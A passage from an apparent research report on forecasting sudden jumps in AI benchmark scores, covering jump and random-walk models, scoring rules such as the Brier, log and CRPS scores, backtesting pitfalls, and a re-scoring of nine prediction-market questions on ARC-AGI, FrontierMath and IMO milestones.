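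The third version adds jumps. Over τ years, a random number N of upward moves occurs, with sizes J₁, J₂ and so on:

y(t + τ) = y(t) + gτ + shocks + J₁ + … + J_N.

The number of jumps in τ years, N, follows a Poisson distribution with mean ρτ, where ρ is the jump rate. If ρ is 0.15 a year and half of all jumps are large enough to cover the remaining distance, the chance that the benchmark falls within a year is 1 − e^(−0.15 × 0.5), or about 7%.

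The rate of 0.15 matches the earlier example with ν = 0.5 and v = 0.3, but v is now only the chance of a jump, which still has to be big enough.

"Half of all jumps" is a strong assumption because it implies a median jump of 4.2 logits, and a mean of about 6 if jump sizes follow an exponential distribution. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 raised scores on three tests by 0.7, 1.0 and 2.8 logits, an average of 1.5. The next table includes both averages and allows for a drift estimated from four past steps.

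| Model | Chance of at least 85% after one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Normal noise | practically zero | 5% |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.1% | 10% |
| Normal noise, jumps averaging 1.5 logits | 1% | 25% |
| Normal noise, jumps averaging 6 logits | 7% | 44% |

With jumps the size of o3's, the one-year chance is about 1% instead of 7%. That may be too low, for two reasons. The eight benchmarks counted earlier gave an estimated 0.07 to 0.29 sudden falls a year, and 7% is already at the bottom of that range. A new method can also bring several gains in quick succession. General models rose by 4.9 logits on ARC-AGI-1 in about seven months, and by more than 5 logits on ARC-AGI-3 in six. If a "jump" means everything a method adds within a year, jumps of more than 4 logits have happened, although both cases come from the same family of tests.

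The jump model's forecast also depends on the current score. If jumps average 1.5 logits, a benchmark at 5% has a 1% chance of falling within a year, while one at 50% with the same drift and noise has about a 7% chance.

### Why wider tails are no substitute for jumps

A forecaster could also get the 7% by raising the yearly normal noise to 2.9 logits, seven times its original value. The 90% interval for next year's score would then run from 0.1% to 91%, too wide to be useful. The jump model gives an 86% chance of no jump in a given year, and the 90% interval for such a year is only about 4% to 14%. The forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about an ordinary year and still allow for a breakthrough.

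The Student t tail also does not measure the chance of a new method. When the tail comes from estimating K, its thickness depends on how much data the forecaster has. If the estimated noise is 0.4 in each case, the chance of reaching 85% within a year is 3.7% with two past steps, 0.13% with four and about 0.0002% with ten. So eight more years of slow progress would make a breakthrough look almost impossible, although those years provide little evidence about methods that nobody has invented yet.

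Wider tails and explicit jumps also differ in symmetry. A t distribution adds as much probability to a large fall as to a large rise, even though no new method lowers a record. Jumps can also affect several tests at once, as the common-shock model allows. A forecaster who widens the tail of each test separately leaves out that connection.

Adding jumps risks double counting. Jumps averaging 6 logits at a rate of 0.15 a year add an average of 0.9 logits a year, nearly twice the drift. If one of the four past steps contained a jump, the estimated drift already includes it, and the jump term counts it again. The drift should therefore be estimated from periods without a jump, though this is hard to do with four data points.

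A breakthrough can change the drift as well as the level, as reasoning models did on most of Epoch AI's capability measures. A forecast with jumps but a fixed drift would have underestimated the rate of progress after the jump, even if it had predicted the jump correctly.

### Backtests of benchmark forecasts

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021, before the current reasoning models existed. They modelled the size of each improvement, in logits, as random, letting the typical size shrink as records accumulate. For 254 benchmarks, they hid the last improvement and predicted it from the earlier ones. The model's error was 16.9% on a measure that penalises large misses heavily, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no improvement.

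The model's scatter matters more here than its average error. A 95% interval for the size of the next improvement spans a factor of about 54, and Erdil and Sevilla estimate that about one improvement in 50 is ten times larger than recent ones. With their coefficients, the first improvement on a new benchmark has a median size of 0.21 logits, and about one first improvement in 70 should be as large as o3's 2.8 logits on FrontierMath. A single jump from 5% to 85% would be much rarer. The chance that the fifth improvement on a benchmark would be that large is about 0.03%.

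The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes sudden, large and broad algorithmic improvements as rare and hard to forecast from past trends, but impossible to rule out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that earlier studies found significant jumps on specific tasks but tended not to find them in general capabilities. This favours including the jump term in models of individual benchmarks rather than in a model of an index that averages many of them.

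More recent backtests have produced very different error rates, mostly because they differ in how much could change between the data and the forecast:

| What the forecaster predicts | Error |
|---|---|
| Later accuracy within one training run (WinoGrande) | about 2 points |
| Upper limit of scores for a given amount of training compute, about one quarter ahead | 2.2 points of coverage |
| Frontier scores from release dates | 12.5 points |
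| Frontier scores through a measure of general ability | 8.2 points |
| Scores from a written description of the test | about 15 points |

The first row comes from *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which extends an S-curve through the earlier checkpoints of a single model. The method doesn't change during the run, so the small error is no surprise. The two rows on frontier scores are the earlier results from Pimpale and colleagues. In the last row, from *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 predicted results without running the test. Its error is an average absolute miss, while Pimpale and colleagues report root-mean-square errors on other benchmarks, so the gap between them shows only roughly how much a trend helps a forecast.

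In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted S-curves to the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of training compute should exceed. They fitted the curves on one period and checked them on the next, in three rounds between 2024 and early 2025. On average, the share of models below the curve differed from the 98% target by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

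An error of 2.2 points is as large as the 2% share of models that were supposed to exceed the curve. Zhang and colleagues checked the curves only at amounts of compute that both periods covered, so they did not test extrapolation to larger models. On four of six tests, the curves were accurate to within two points. On hard mathematics problems, newer models exceeded the limit more often than expected, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a new kind of training recipe could raise the limit at the same compute.

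Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their combined scale of general capability from September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Results on a single benchmark can therefore be far from what was forecast even when the average across many benchmarks stays close to its trend.

Their method for detecting accelerations was less reliable. In simulated data, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations without one. In the real data, it dated a 1.95-fold acceleration to April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models. A forecaster who raises the drift after every such signal will often be reacting to noise.

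Epoch AI also backtested the trend curves it compared, fitting each one to the data up to a certain date, measuring its error over the next six months, and then repeating this with more data. The version that usually had the lowest error used separate lines for reasoning models, a label nobody could have applied before such models existed. Its success shows that a jump and a new slope describe the change well, but not that anyone could have predicted when the change would come.

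Most of these backtests cover tests on which scores were already rising, and they report average errors. If a benchmark forecast to stay at 5% reached 85%, the forecast would miss by 80 points, more than six times the 12.5-point error reported by Pimpale and colleagues. An average error gives almost no information about how often misses of that size occur.

### Short series and changing tests

The mathematics fails when there are too few scores. With three past steps, the t distribution has infinite variance, and with two it has no mean. In mid-2024, the two general-model scores used earlier for ARC-AGI-1 provided only one step, which is not enough to estimate noise. With so few scores, the forecaster has to borrow K from other benchmarks, as Farmer and Lafond borrowed θ from other technologies.

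A few new data points can reflect a real change in drift, but they are hard to trust at the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or increased by a factor of about 3.3 a year. METR's original report also noted a possible faster trend since 2024, based on only six data points. An updated version of the test later supported the faster trend.

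The update changed the scale. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR measured with both versions. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Growth of 3.3 times a year would therefore appear as 4.2 times on the new scale with no change in the models. That explains only a small part of the rise to tenfold growth, but a forecaster who joined the two series without correction would have overstated the acceleration. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% difference in scale would take about 31 models measured on both versions, assuming the same noise and spread of scores.

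### Records that only rise and scores with a ceiling

A random walk can predict a drop in the best score, which is impossible. In the worked example, the walk has an 11% chance of ending the year below its starting point. With monthly steps and the same yearly drift and noise, the chance of a drop in any one month is 36%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fits three types of smooth curve to records. This approach avoids predicting a drop but leaves out the long flat stretches between records.

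One repair is to treat the walk as hidden progress and the record as its highest point so far. This matters for threshold questions because a continuous walk without drift is twice as likely to have crossed a threshold by a given date as to be above it on that date. Erdil and Sevilla instead model only the size of improvements, which are positive by definition, so the forecaster needs a separate model for when records occur.

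Attempts become more frequent and better over time, so a fixed distribution is the wrong starting point for forecasting when records will fall. According to the theory of extremes, if every attempt were an independent draw from a fixed distribution, records would quickly become rare, with each gap about e (2.7) times as long as the one before. Erdil and Sevilla found that the gaps instead stayed constant or grew slowly in both video-game speedruns and machine learning.

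Errors in the answer key can keep the highest attainable score, L, below 100%. The forecaster should then take the logit of score/L rather than of the raw score. With L = 90%, the distance from 5% to 85% grows from 4.7 to 5.7 logits, and at a drift of 0.5 logits per year the expected wait rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. With L = 87%, the wait is 13.1 years.

These ceilings are realistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* puts the error rate of SWE-bench Verified at 5% to 10% and reports that at least one of the models it ran had solved 87% of the problems. A later model may solve more, so 87% is not a hard limit. The work on S-curves showed that early scores are of very little use for estimating a ceiling, so a forecaster should estimate L by checking a sample of answers.

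### Jump sizes from a handful of events

The jump model gives the most useful answers in the worked example, but it rests on the least data. Suppose the forecaster treats o3's three gains as a sample from an exponential distribution. Their average is 1.5 logits, but a 90% confidence interval for the true mean runs from 0.7 to 5.5. With a jump rate of 0.15, the chance that the benchmark falls within a year is less than 0.1% if the true mean is 0.7 and about 7% if it is 5.5. Even this range is too narrow, because all three gains came from one model on one day, and OpenAI chose which results to present.

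Larger datasets can still contain few jumps. Erdil and Sevilla had 25 speedrunning series with at least 50 records each, but only a few showed a clear break in trend and none seemed to have two, so they decided they could not test a model of such breaks. A forecaster who needs a jump rate can estimate one from how often past benchmarks fell, but should try several jump-size distributions and report how much the forecast changes.

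## How forecasts of sudden falls are scored

Adding a jump term can improve forecasts or make them worse, and the only way to find out is to compare forecasts with and without it on past questions. The comparison needs a scoring rule, which is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. (The worked figures in this section are this report's own calculations for invented questions, unless a source is named.)

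### Three scoring rules

The Brier score, used for yes/no questions, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a benchmark a 10% chance of falling this year scores 0.9² = 0.81 if it falls and 0.1² = 0.01 if it doesn't.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A 10% forecast that a benchmark will fall scores ln 0.1 = −2.30 if it falls and ln 0.9 = −0.11 if it doesn't. Higher is better, and the maximum on a yes/no question is 0. When the outcome is a number, such as a test score, the probability density at that number replaces the probability.

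The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is for numerical outcomes only. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, and let y be the actual outcome. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 from y upwards and 0 below it. This adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. Suppose a forecaster thinks a benchmark's best score will be either 10% or 20%, with equal chances, and it turns out to be 20%. Between those values F is 0.5 and should have been 0, so the CRPS is 0.5² × 10 = 2.5 percentage points. Lower is better. For a forecast that consists of a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

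All three rules are proper, meaning forecasters get the best average score by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a fall is q but states p. The expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope is 2(p − q), so it is lowest at p = q. The slope of the expected log score is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is also zero only at p = q.

A rule that scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome is not proper. If a forecaster believes the chance of a fall is q and states p, the expected score is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). This is a straight line in p, so anyone who thinks a fall less likely than not does best by stating 0%. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting site Metaculus illustrates this with a die. A forecaster who states a 5% chance of rolling a six averages 0.80, while one who states the true 17% averages 0.72.

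A proper scoring rule guarantees only that the true distribution scores best on average. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, stress that different proper rules can rank the same two imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. Every benchmark forecast is imperfect, so the ranking can depend on the choice of rule.

### How a surprise affects each score

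The earlier benchmark at 5% had three different chances of reaching 85% within a year, depending on the model. The table scores all three.

| Model | Stated chance | Brier if it falls | Log score if it falls | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise | 1 in 10²⁵ | 1.00 | −57.6 | 0.00 |
| Student t noise | 0.09% | 1.00 | −7.0 | 0.00 |
| Large jumps | 7% | 0.86 | −2.7 | −0.07 |

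Unlike the log score, the Brier score can't get worse than 1, so it barely distinguishes a forecaster who thought the fall unlikely from one who thought it practically impossible.

The CRPS also penalizes misses mildly on numerical questions, because it grows only in proportion to the distance between forecast and outcome. Suppose a trend forecast for next year's best score is normal, with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points. A second forecaster gives that forecast 90% of the weight and spreads the other 10% evenly over scores from 30% to 100%.

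| Score | Trend, quiet year | Mixture, quiet year | Trend, jump to 70% | Mixture, jump to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log (higher is better) | −3.0 | −3.1 | −74.5 | −6.6 |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 2.8 | 3.2 | 57.2 | 48.4 |

The quiet-year figures are averages over outcomes drawn from the trend forecast. If 3 in 100 such questions end in a jump to 70%, the fat-tailed mixture scores better than the trend by 1.9 per question on the log score but worse by 0.13 points on the CRPS.

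This also happens with less extreme numbers. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) compares two forecasts of a disease count that turned out to be 190. The first had a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second had a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The first did better on the log score because it had the thicker tail, while the second did better on a close relative of the CRPS because it was nearer the outcome.

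The better rule depends on the forecast's purpose. Bracher and colleagues suggest the log score where a single badly wrong forecast would have severe consequences, and Metaculus chose it over the Brier score because it is more sensitive to rare events. The main objection to the log score is that a few outliers can decide the result. In the table above, one jump outweighs about 645 quiet questions. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) points out that this sensitivity to outliers can favour models with a large variance even when they are worse in most cases.

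The organisers of FluSight, a US influenza forecasting contest, limited the penalty for surprises by cutting off the log score at −10, but Bracher and colleagues note that the truncated score is no longer proper. Metaculus limits the penalty by adjusting the forecasts instead. It adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every numerical forecast and keeps yes/no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

A different weakness of the CRPS is that it depends on the scale. Equal misses in percentage points can be very unequal in logits, so switching scales can change which forecast scores better. The switch changes both forecasts' log scores by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same.

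No proper scoring rule can fully check the shape of a forecast's tail. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, give an example in which a forecast that doubles the true extreme quantiles and one that halves them have about the same expected CRPS. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, under any proper rule, a forecast with the wrong tail behaviour can score almost as well as the true distribution. A backtest can show whether giving some probability to jumps improved the score, but not how likely still larger jumps are.

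### The price of insurance against a jump

A forecaster can insure a trend forecast by mixing in a share ε of a jump forecast:

mixture density = (1 − ε) × trend density + ε × jump density.

If the jump forecast has almost no density where quiet outcomes land, the mixture's density on a quiet question is 1 − ε times the trend's, and its log score is lower than the trend's by −ln(1 − ε). If the jump density is R times the trend density where jumps land, the mixture's density there is 1 − ε + εR times the trend's, and its log score is higher by ln(1 − ε + εR).

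With ε = 0.1 and R = 50, each quiet question costs −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and each jump gains ln 5.9 = 1.77. If a fraction q of questions end in a jump, the insurance breaks even when 1.77q = 0.105(1 − q), which gives q = 5.6%. The general formula is

q = −ln(1 − ε) / ln(1 + εR/(1 − ε)).

| Share ε | Cost per quiet question | Break-even, R = 10 | Break-even, R = 50 | Break-even, R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
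| 1% | 0.010 | 10.4% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 0.051 | 12.1% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 14.1% | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 0.223 | 17.8% | 8.6% | 4.0% |

As ε shrinks, the break-even frequency approaches 1/R. Some insurance is therefore worth buying whenever jumps are more common than that. The share with the best average score is

ε = (qR − 1)/(R − 1),

which is slightly below the jump frequency itself. If jumps occur on 10% of questions and R = 50, the best share is 8.2%. There is only one best share because the log score is a concave function of the weights, as Geweke and Amisano (2009) note in *Optimal Prediction Pools*. They also find that the best mixture generally gives positive weight to several models.

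R depends heavily on how thick the trend forecast's own tail is, so a forecaster who already has a fat tail gains less from adding jumps. Suppose the jump forecast is spread evenly from 3 to 13 standard deviations above the trend, and a jump lands at 5. If the trend has a normal tail, R is about 67,000, and giving the jump forecast a 10% share breaks even if jumps happen 1.2% of the time. If the trend has a Student t tail with 3 degrees of freedom and the same scale, R is 24 and the break-even frequency is 8.2%.

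The eight benchmarks counted earlier gave an estimate of 0.07 to 0.29 sudden falls a year. If jumps are as common as sudden falls, they would occur on 7% to 25% of one-year questions, so a 10% share with R = 50 would improve the expected score. At the lower rate, jumps would occur on only 3.4% of six-month questions. A 10% share would then worsen the expected score, and the best share would be about 1.5%.

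Under the CRPS, the break-even frequency of jumps doesn't depend on R. If quiet outcomes follow the trend forecast and jumps follow the jump forecast, giving the jump forecast a share ε of the weight worsens the score by ε²D on the average quiet question and improves it by (2ε − ε²)D on the average jump, where D is the area under the squared difference between the two forecasts' cumulative curves. D cancels, so the break-even frequency is ε/2, or 5% for a 10% share.

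The same method applies to a question about whether a benchmark will fall by a fixed date. Raising the forecast from 0.1% to 7% lowers the log score by 0.072 if the benchmark stands and raises it by 4.25 if it falls, so the higher forecast scores better on average if more than 1.7% of such benchmarks fall. On the Brier score, the break-even frequency is 3.55%, halfway between the two forecasts. If the true frequency is 2.5%, the 7% forecast does better on the log score and the 0.1% forecast does better on the Brier score.

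### Traps in testing on the past

A test that includes only famous surprises counts every gain from the insurance but leaves out its losses on questions that ended without a jump. Suppose 3 of 100 questions ended in a jump. With ε = 0.1 and R = 50, the insurance loses 4.9 in total. If a tester collects all three jumps but only 12 of the 97 other questions, the insurance appears to gain 4.1.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) call this problem the *Forecaster's Dilemma*. In their simulation, one forecaster knew the true distribution and another shifted it upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome. Over all cases, the first had a CRPS of 0.46 and the second 2.05, where lower is better. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the biased forecaster scored better, with 0.79 against 0.96. Testers may therefore select cases based on the forecast, but not on the outcome.

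Tuning the jump forecast's share on the same questions used for scoring also makes the insurance look better than it is. If 2 of 20 questions ended in a jump, the best share for R = 50 is 8.2%, which gains 0.08 per question on those 20 questions. But if the true frequency is 2%, two or more jumps in 20 questions still happen about 6% of the time, and the tuned share then loses 0.05 per future question on average. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that optimised weights did worse in small samples, while equal weights were robust. The location of the jump forecast can be tuned too. For example, centring it on 76% after seeing o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 gives a very high R.

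A third mistake is to treat correlated questions as independent. If one new method causes jumps on three questions, the average score is still a fair estimate, but the three jumps reflect only one event. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, recommend averaging scores within groups that are likely to be correlated, such as all forecasts made on one date, before testing for a difference. Questions from the same period that had no jump need the same grouping.

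Even independent questions provide little evidence. If jumps occur on 10% of questions, the 10% share with R = 50 gains an average of 0.083 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.56. The average gain reaches two standard errors only after about 190 independent questions. Similarly, when Metaculus tried ranking users by average score, the top places went to lucky people who had answered fewer than five questions.

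Forecasts of when a benchmark will fall are harder to score if it is still standing at the cutoff. Leaving out these censored cases would favour forecasters who expect early falls. A tester can instead score them by the logarithm of the forecast probability that the benchmark would last at least until the cutoff. The time-invariant rule gives a five-year-old benchmark a 5/7 probability of lasting another two years, so if it does, the rule's log score is −0.34. The CRPS can also score these cases if its integral stops at the cutoff.

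A question about whether a benchmark will fall within a year can close early if the benchmark falls, but otherwise stays open until the year ends. If a site averages scores only over the days a question was open, forecasters gain by stating a high chance of a fall at first and lowering it later. Metaculus prevents this by averaging over the whole planned period and assigning a score of zero to the days after an early resolution. A tester can avoid the problem by scoring one forecast per question, made on a fixed date.

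### Rules for the two tests

In both tests below, one on threshold dates and one on scores, each forecast may use only scores, release dates and falls that were public on the forecast date. For example, a forecast made in 2024 can't use the rate of 0.29 falls a year, because that rate comes from data up to March 2026.

The base rate also excludes the benchmark being scored. These two rules can leave very little data. In June 2024, ARC-AGI-1 was the only one of the eight counted benchmarks that was more than a year old. Without it, the base rate for a forecast about ARC-AGI-1 is just the prior of one fall in five benchmark-years, or 0.2 a year. That prior was chosen in 2026, so the result should also be checked with the weaker prior of one fall in twenty benchmark-years.

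Control cases, where no sudden fall occurred, have to come from the same surveys and question sets as the surprises, and every usable question in a set is included. The adjusted and unadjusted forecasts are scored on the same questions, and the same set of adjustments applies to every question. The main measure is the log score, reported with the Brier score or CRPS. Questions affected by the same event are treated as one group when the strength of the evidence is judged.

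These rules can't remove hindsight completely. The adjustments became attractive partly because of o3's performance in December 2024, so a good result on questions from that month is weaker evidence than the same result on later questions.

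## Re-scoring forecasts of when a threshold would be crossed

Most of the dated forecasts come from Metaculus and from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money and a price of 49% stands for a 49% chance. Nine of their questions have a crowd forecast, at least a rough date for it, and a known or reasonably clear outcome. Six ended in a yes and three in a no. (The model probabilities, scores and interpolations below are this report's own calculations.)

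### Nine questions and their outcomes

The most famous case is Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), a question about ARC-AGI-1 that opened on 24 July 2024 and had four forecasters. Their median answer was 8 July 2026, with quartiles in June 2025 and March 2028. The question resolved on 20 December 2024, the day the o3 results came out and half a year before the lower quartile.

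Larger crowds bet on ARC-AGI-1 elsewhere, but under stricter rules. In Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, 202 traders put the chance at 49% shortly before o3 appeared. The prize required 85% on the private test set, where closed models such as o3 cannot compete. Nobody claimed it, partly because the 2025 contest switched to ARC-AGI-2. Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* allowed closed models but limited costs to roughly $10,000. It resolved no for 2024 because o3's best run cost far more than that. In the autumn of 2025, its 66 traders gave an 82% chance of success by 1 January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro achieved a verified 90.5% within the cost limit that December, so the comparison counts the 2026 deadline as met.

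The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, also produced two questions with opposite outcomes. About 2,900 people traded in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, and the price was 45% shortly before the July 2025 contest. Willison reported in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that OpenAI then announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level under the same rules as the human contestants. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* also requires the model to be open source. In autumn 2024, the median forecast among its 281 forecasters was July 2026, and the lower quartile was March 2025. The July 2025 result did not settle that question because OpenAI's model was not open source.

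In autumn 2025, traders in Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* gave a 6% chance that the winner of the prize contest would reach 50% that year. Contest entries must be open source and run on about $50 of computing. The winner scored 24%, so the market resolved no, as traders had expected. The forecast can look like another large miss because scores on the public leaderboard were much higher. The record there stood at 54% before Google's jump to 84.6% in February 2026, according to a trader in Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The comparison uses an earlier price from the contest market, 17% in about mid-July, because it left more time for a surprise.

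The traders were less confident about the next contest. In February 2026, 75 of them put the chance at 46% in Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?*, which required an open-source program to score 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The price was 45% in June. The prize would have counted as a control case in November, but it became a fall in December, when Yi-Chia Chen won it with a score of 91.25%, as EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reported.

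The last two questions concern 2026. In spring, 112 traders on Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* put the chance at 35%. The question counts only the original problems. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, a harder set added later. A model with that score should also pass 85% on the easier original problems, so the comparison treats this as a yes. Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* had only 26 traders. Between mid-April and mid-June, they gave a 15% chance that a model would reach 50% before July and a 52% chance before January 2027. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness on 3 September.

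### Inputs for the three models

The single-benchmark rule needs only the benchmark's age. ARC-AGI-1 dates from November 2019, FrontierMath from November 2024, ARC-AGI-2 from March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 from March 2026. The IMO has no release date as an AI benchmark, so its age is counted from 8 March 2021, when Metaculus opened its question.

The pooled base rate combines the prior, which is equivalent to observing one fall in five benchmark-years, with the record of the eight counted benchmarks, under the rules set out earlier. For the two forecasts from spring 2026, the record ends on 1 March.

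For the new-method hazard, μ is 0.05 and ν is 0.5, as in the earlier example. That example used an average v of 0.3. Here v is 0.45 for the ARC tests, which are easy for people and hard for models, and 0.15 for the two mathematics tests, which are hard for almost everyone. The resulting hazards are 0.275 and 0.125 a year. These values were chosen in 2026, so they involve some hindsight.

Two crowd figures need interpolation, because Metaculus gives quartiles instead of a probability for a fixed deadline. Spreading the probability evenly between the known dates gives 12% for ARC-AGI-1 by the end of 2024 and 32% for open-source IMO gold by the end of July 2025.

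| Question | Forecast date | People | Forecasters | Single-benchmark rule | Pooled base rate | New-method hazard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 85% at any cost by end of 2024 | Jul 2024 | 4 | 12% | 8.5% | 8.1% | 11% | Yes |
| IMO gold by open-source AI by July 2025 | about Nov 2024 | 281 | 32% | 17% | 7.4% | 8.9% | No |
| ARC-AGI-1, 85% on the private set by end of 2025 | about Dec 2024 | 202 | 49% | 18% | 16% | 26% | No |
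| IMO gold by any AI by end of 2025 | Jul 2025 | 2,900 | 45% | 9.6% | 12% | 5.6% | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2, 50% in the 2025 contest | about Jul 2025 | 55 | 17% | 60% | 12% | 12% | No |
| ARC-AGI-1, 85% within the cost limit by 1 Jan 2026 | about Oct 2025 | 66 | 82% | 2.8% | 4.4% | 4.6% | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2, 85% in the contest by end of 2026 | about Feb 2026 | 75 | 46% | 51% | 18% | 22% | Yes |
| FrontierMath, above 85% by end of 2026 | about Apr 2026 | 112 | 35% | 35% | 19% | 9.0% | Yes |
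| ARC-AGI-3, 50% by end of 2026 | about May 2026 | 26 | 52% | 82% | 16% | 16% | Yes |

### The forecasters did better than all three models

| | Average log score | On the six yes outcomes | On the three no outcomes | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | −0.76 | −0.94 | −0.42 | 0.27 |
| Single-benchmark rule | −1.29 | −1.72 | −0.43 | 0.41 |
| Pooled base rate | −1.48 | −2.15 | −0.13 | 0.51 |
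| New-method hazard | −1.60 | −2.32 | −0.17 | 0.54 |
| 50% for every question | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.25 |

All three models scored worse than the crowds on both measures. The crowds did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%, but the selection of questions favored that forecast, since six of the nine resolved yes.

The middle columns show where each forecast lost points. They can't be used to rank the forecasts because they group the questions by outcome. The base rate and the new-method hazard did well when nothing happened but lost far more points on the yes outcomes, where they never gave a probability above 22%.

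The weaker prior of one fall in twenty benchmark-years worsens the base rate's average log score to −2.04. If we choose the hazard after seeing the nine outcomes, the constant hazard that fits them best is about 1.6 a year, eight times the 0.2 that the prior implies. Even that hazard scores −0.84, which is worse than the forecasters. The low hazard is therefore only part of the problem, and the rest comes from what the models leave out, above all the benchmark's current score.

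### ARC-AGI-1 in July 2024

In July 2024, the single-benchmark rule gave an 8% chance that ARC-AGI-1 would reach 85% by 20 December. Its median date was spring 2029, nearly three years later than the median of the four Metaculus forecasters. The pooled base rate, then just the prior, had a median of July 2029, and the new-method hazard had a median of early 2027. Each of the three adjustments would therefore have made a forecaster more surprised by o3 than the Metaculus forecasters were.

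The three models had log scores between −2.2 and −2.5, and the forecasters scored −2.1. The tight trend forecast described earlier would have done much worse, at −9.7. Any of these adjustments would have greatly helped someone relying on that trend line, but few of the people who bet on these questions seem to have relied on it.

The forecasters had a reason for their optimism. In June, Greenblatt had described the method behind his 43% score in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. None of the three models accounts for such scores.

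The date of the Metaculus forecast is also uncertain. The four people could have answered at any time between July and December, and the table assumes they answered on the first day. If they answered on 1 December, their probability of a fall by the end of the year drops to about 4% and the single-benchmark rule's drops to 1.6%. The order stays the same, but the outcome is more surprising under every forecast.

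The larger crowd on Manifold was more optimistic than the small one on Metaculus. Interpolating the Metaculus quartiles gives a 37% chance of a score of 85% by the end of 2025, while the Manifold traders gave a 49% chance for the harder private-set version. The traders were betting later in the year, after better results had come in. One cited a November paper on test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters while it works on a task. Combined with program search, the technique reached 61.9% on the public tasks. All three models beat the crowd on this question because they gave low probabilities and nobody claimed the prize. But the prize went unclaimed as much because the organisers changed tests as because the tasks were difficult.

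### Scores close to the threshold

Every model had its largest single loss on ARC-AGI-1 within the cost limit. Because the benchmark had stood for six years, the rule gave a 2.8% chance that it would fall in the next two months, while the traders gave 82%. One trader had noted in Manifold's comments that a cheaper run had already scored 83% on the public tasks, two points below the threshold.

The random walk from the section on trends gets much closer using only the score. With a drift of 0.5 logits a year and noise of 0.4, a benchmark at 83% has about a 35% chance of reaching 85% in two months. This is still far below 82%, but its log score would be −1.05, compared with −3.6 for the single-benchmark rule.

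The calculation for the IMO question has the same weakness. Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal level in 2024, and everyone betting in July 2025 knew it. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, written just before the contest, described the baseline as high but noted that no AI system had yet achieved a gold-medal score. A calculation based on four years without gold leaves out the silver-medal result and the high baseline. Counting contests instead of years helps a little. AI systems had failed to win gold at four contests since the question opened, so Laplace's rule gives them a 1/6 chance at the next one, or 17% instead of 9.6%.

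Crowds don't always use such information well either. In an earlier copy of the same market, Manifold's traders had put the chance of gold at 82%, but they became less confident as the contest approached. Some pointed to current models' poor olympiad results, and one argued that o3 was very bad at olympiad problems. If the comparison used the earlier price, the forecasters' log score on this question would improve from −0.80 to −0.20.

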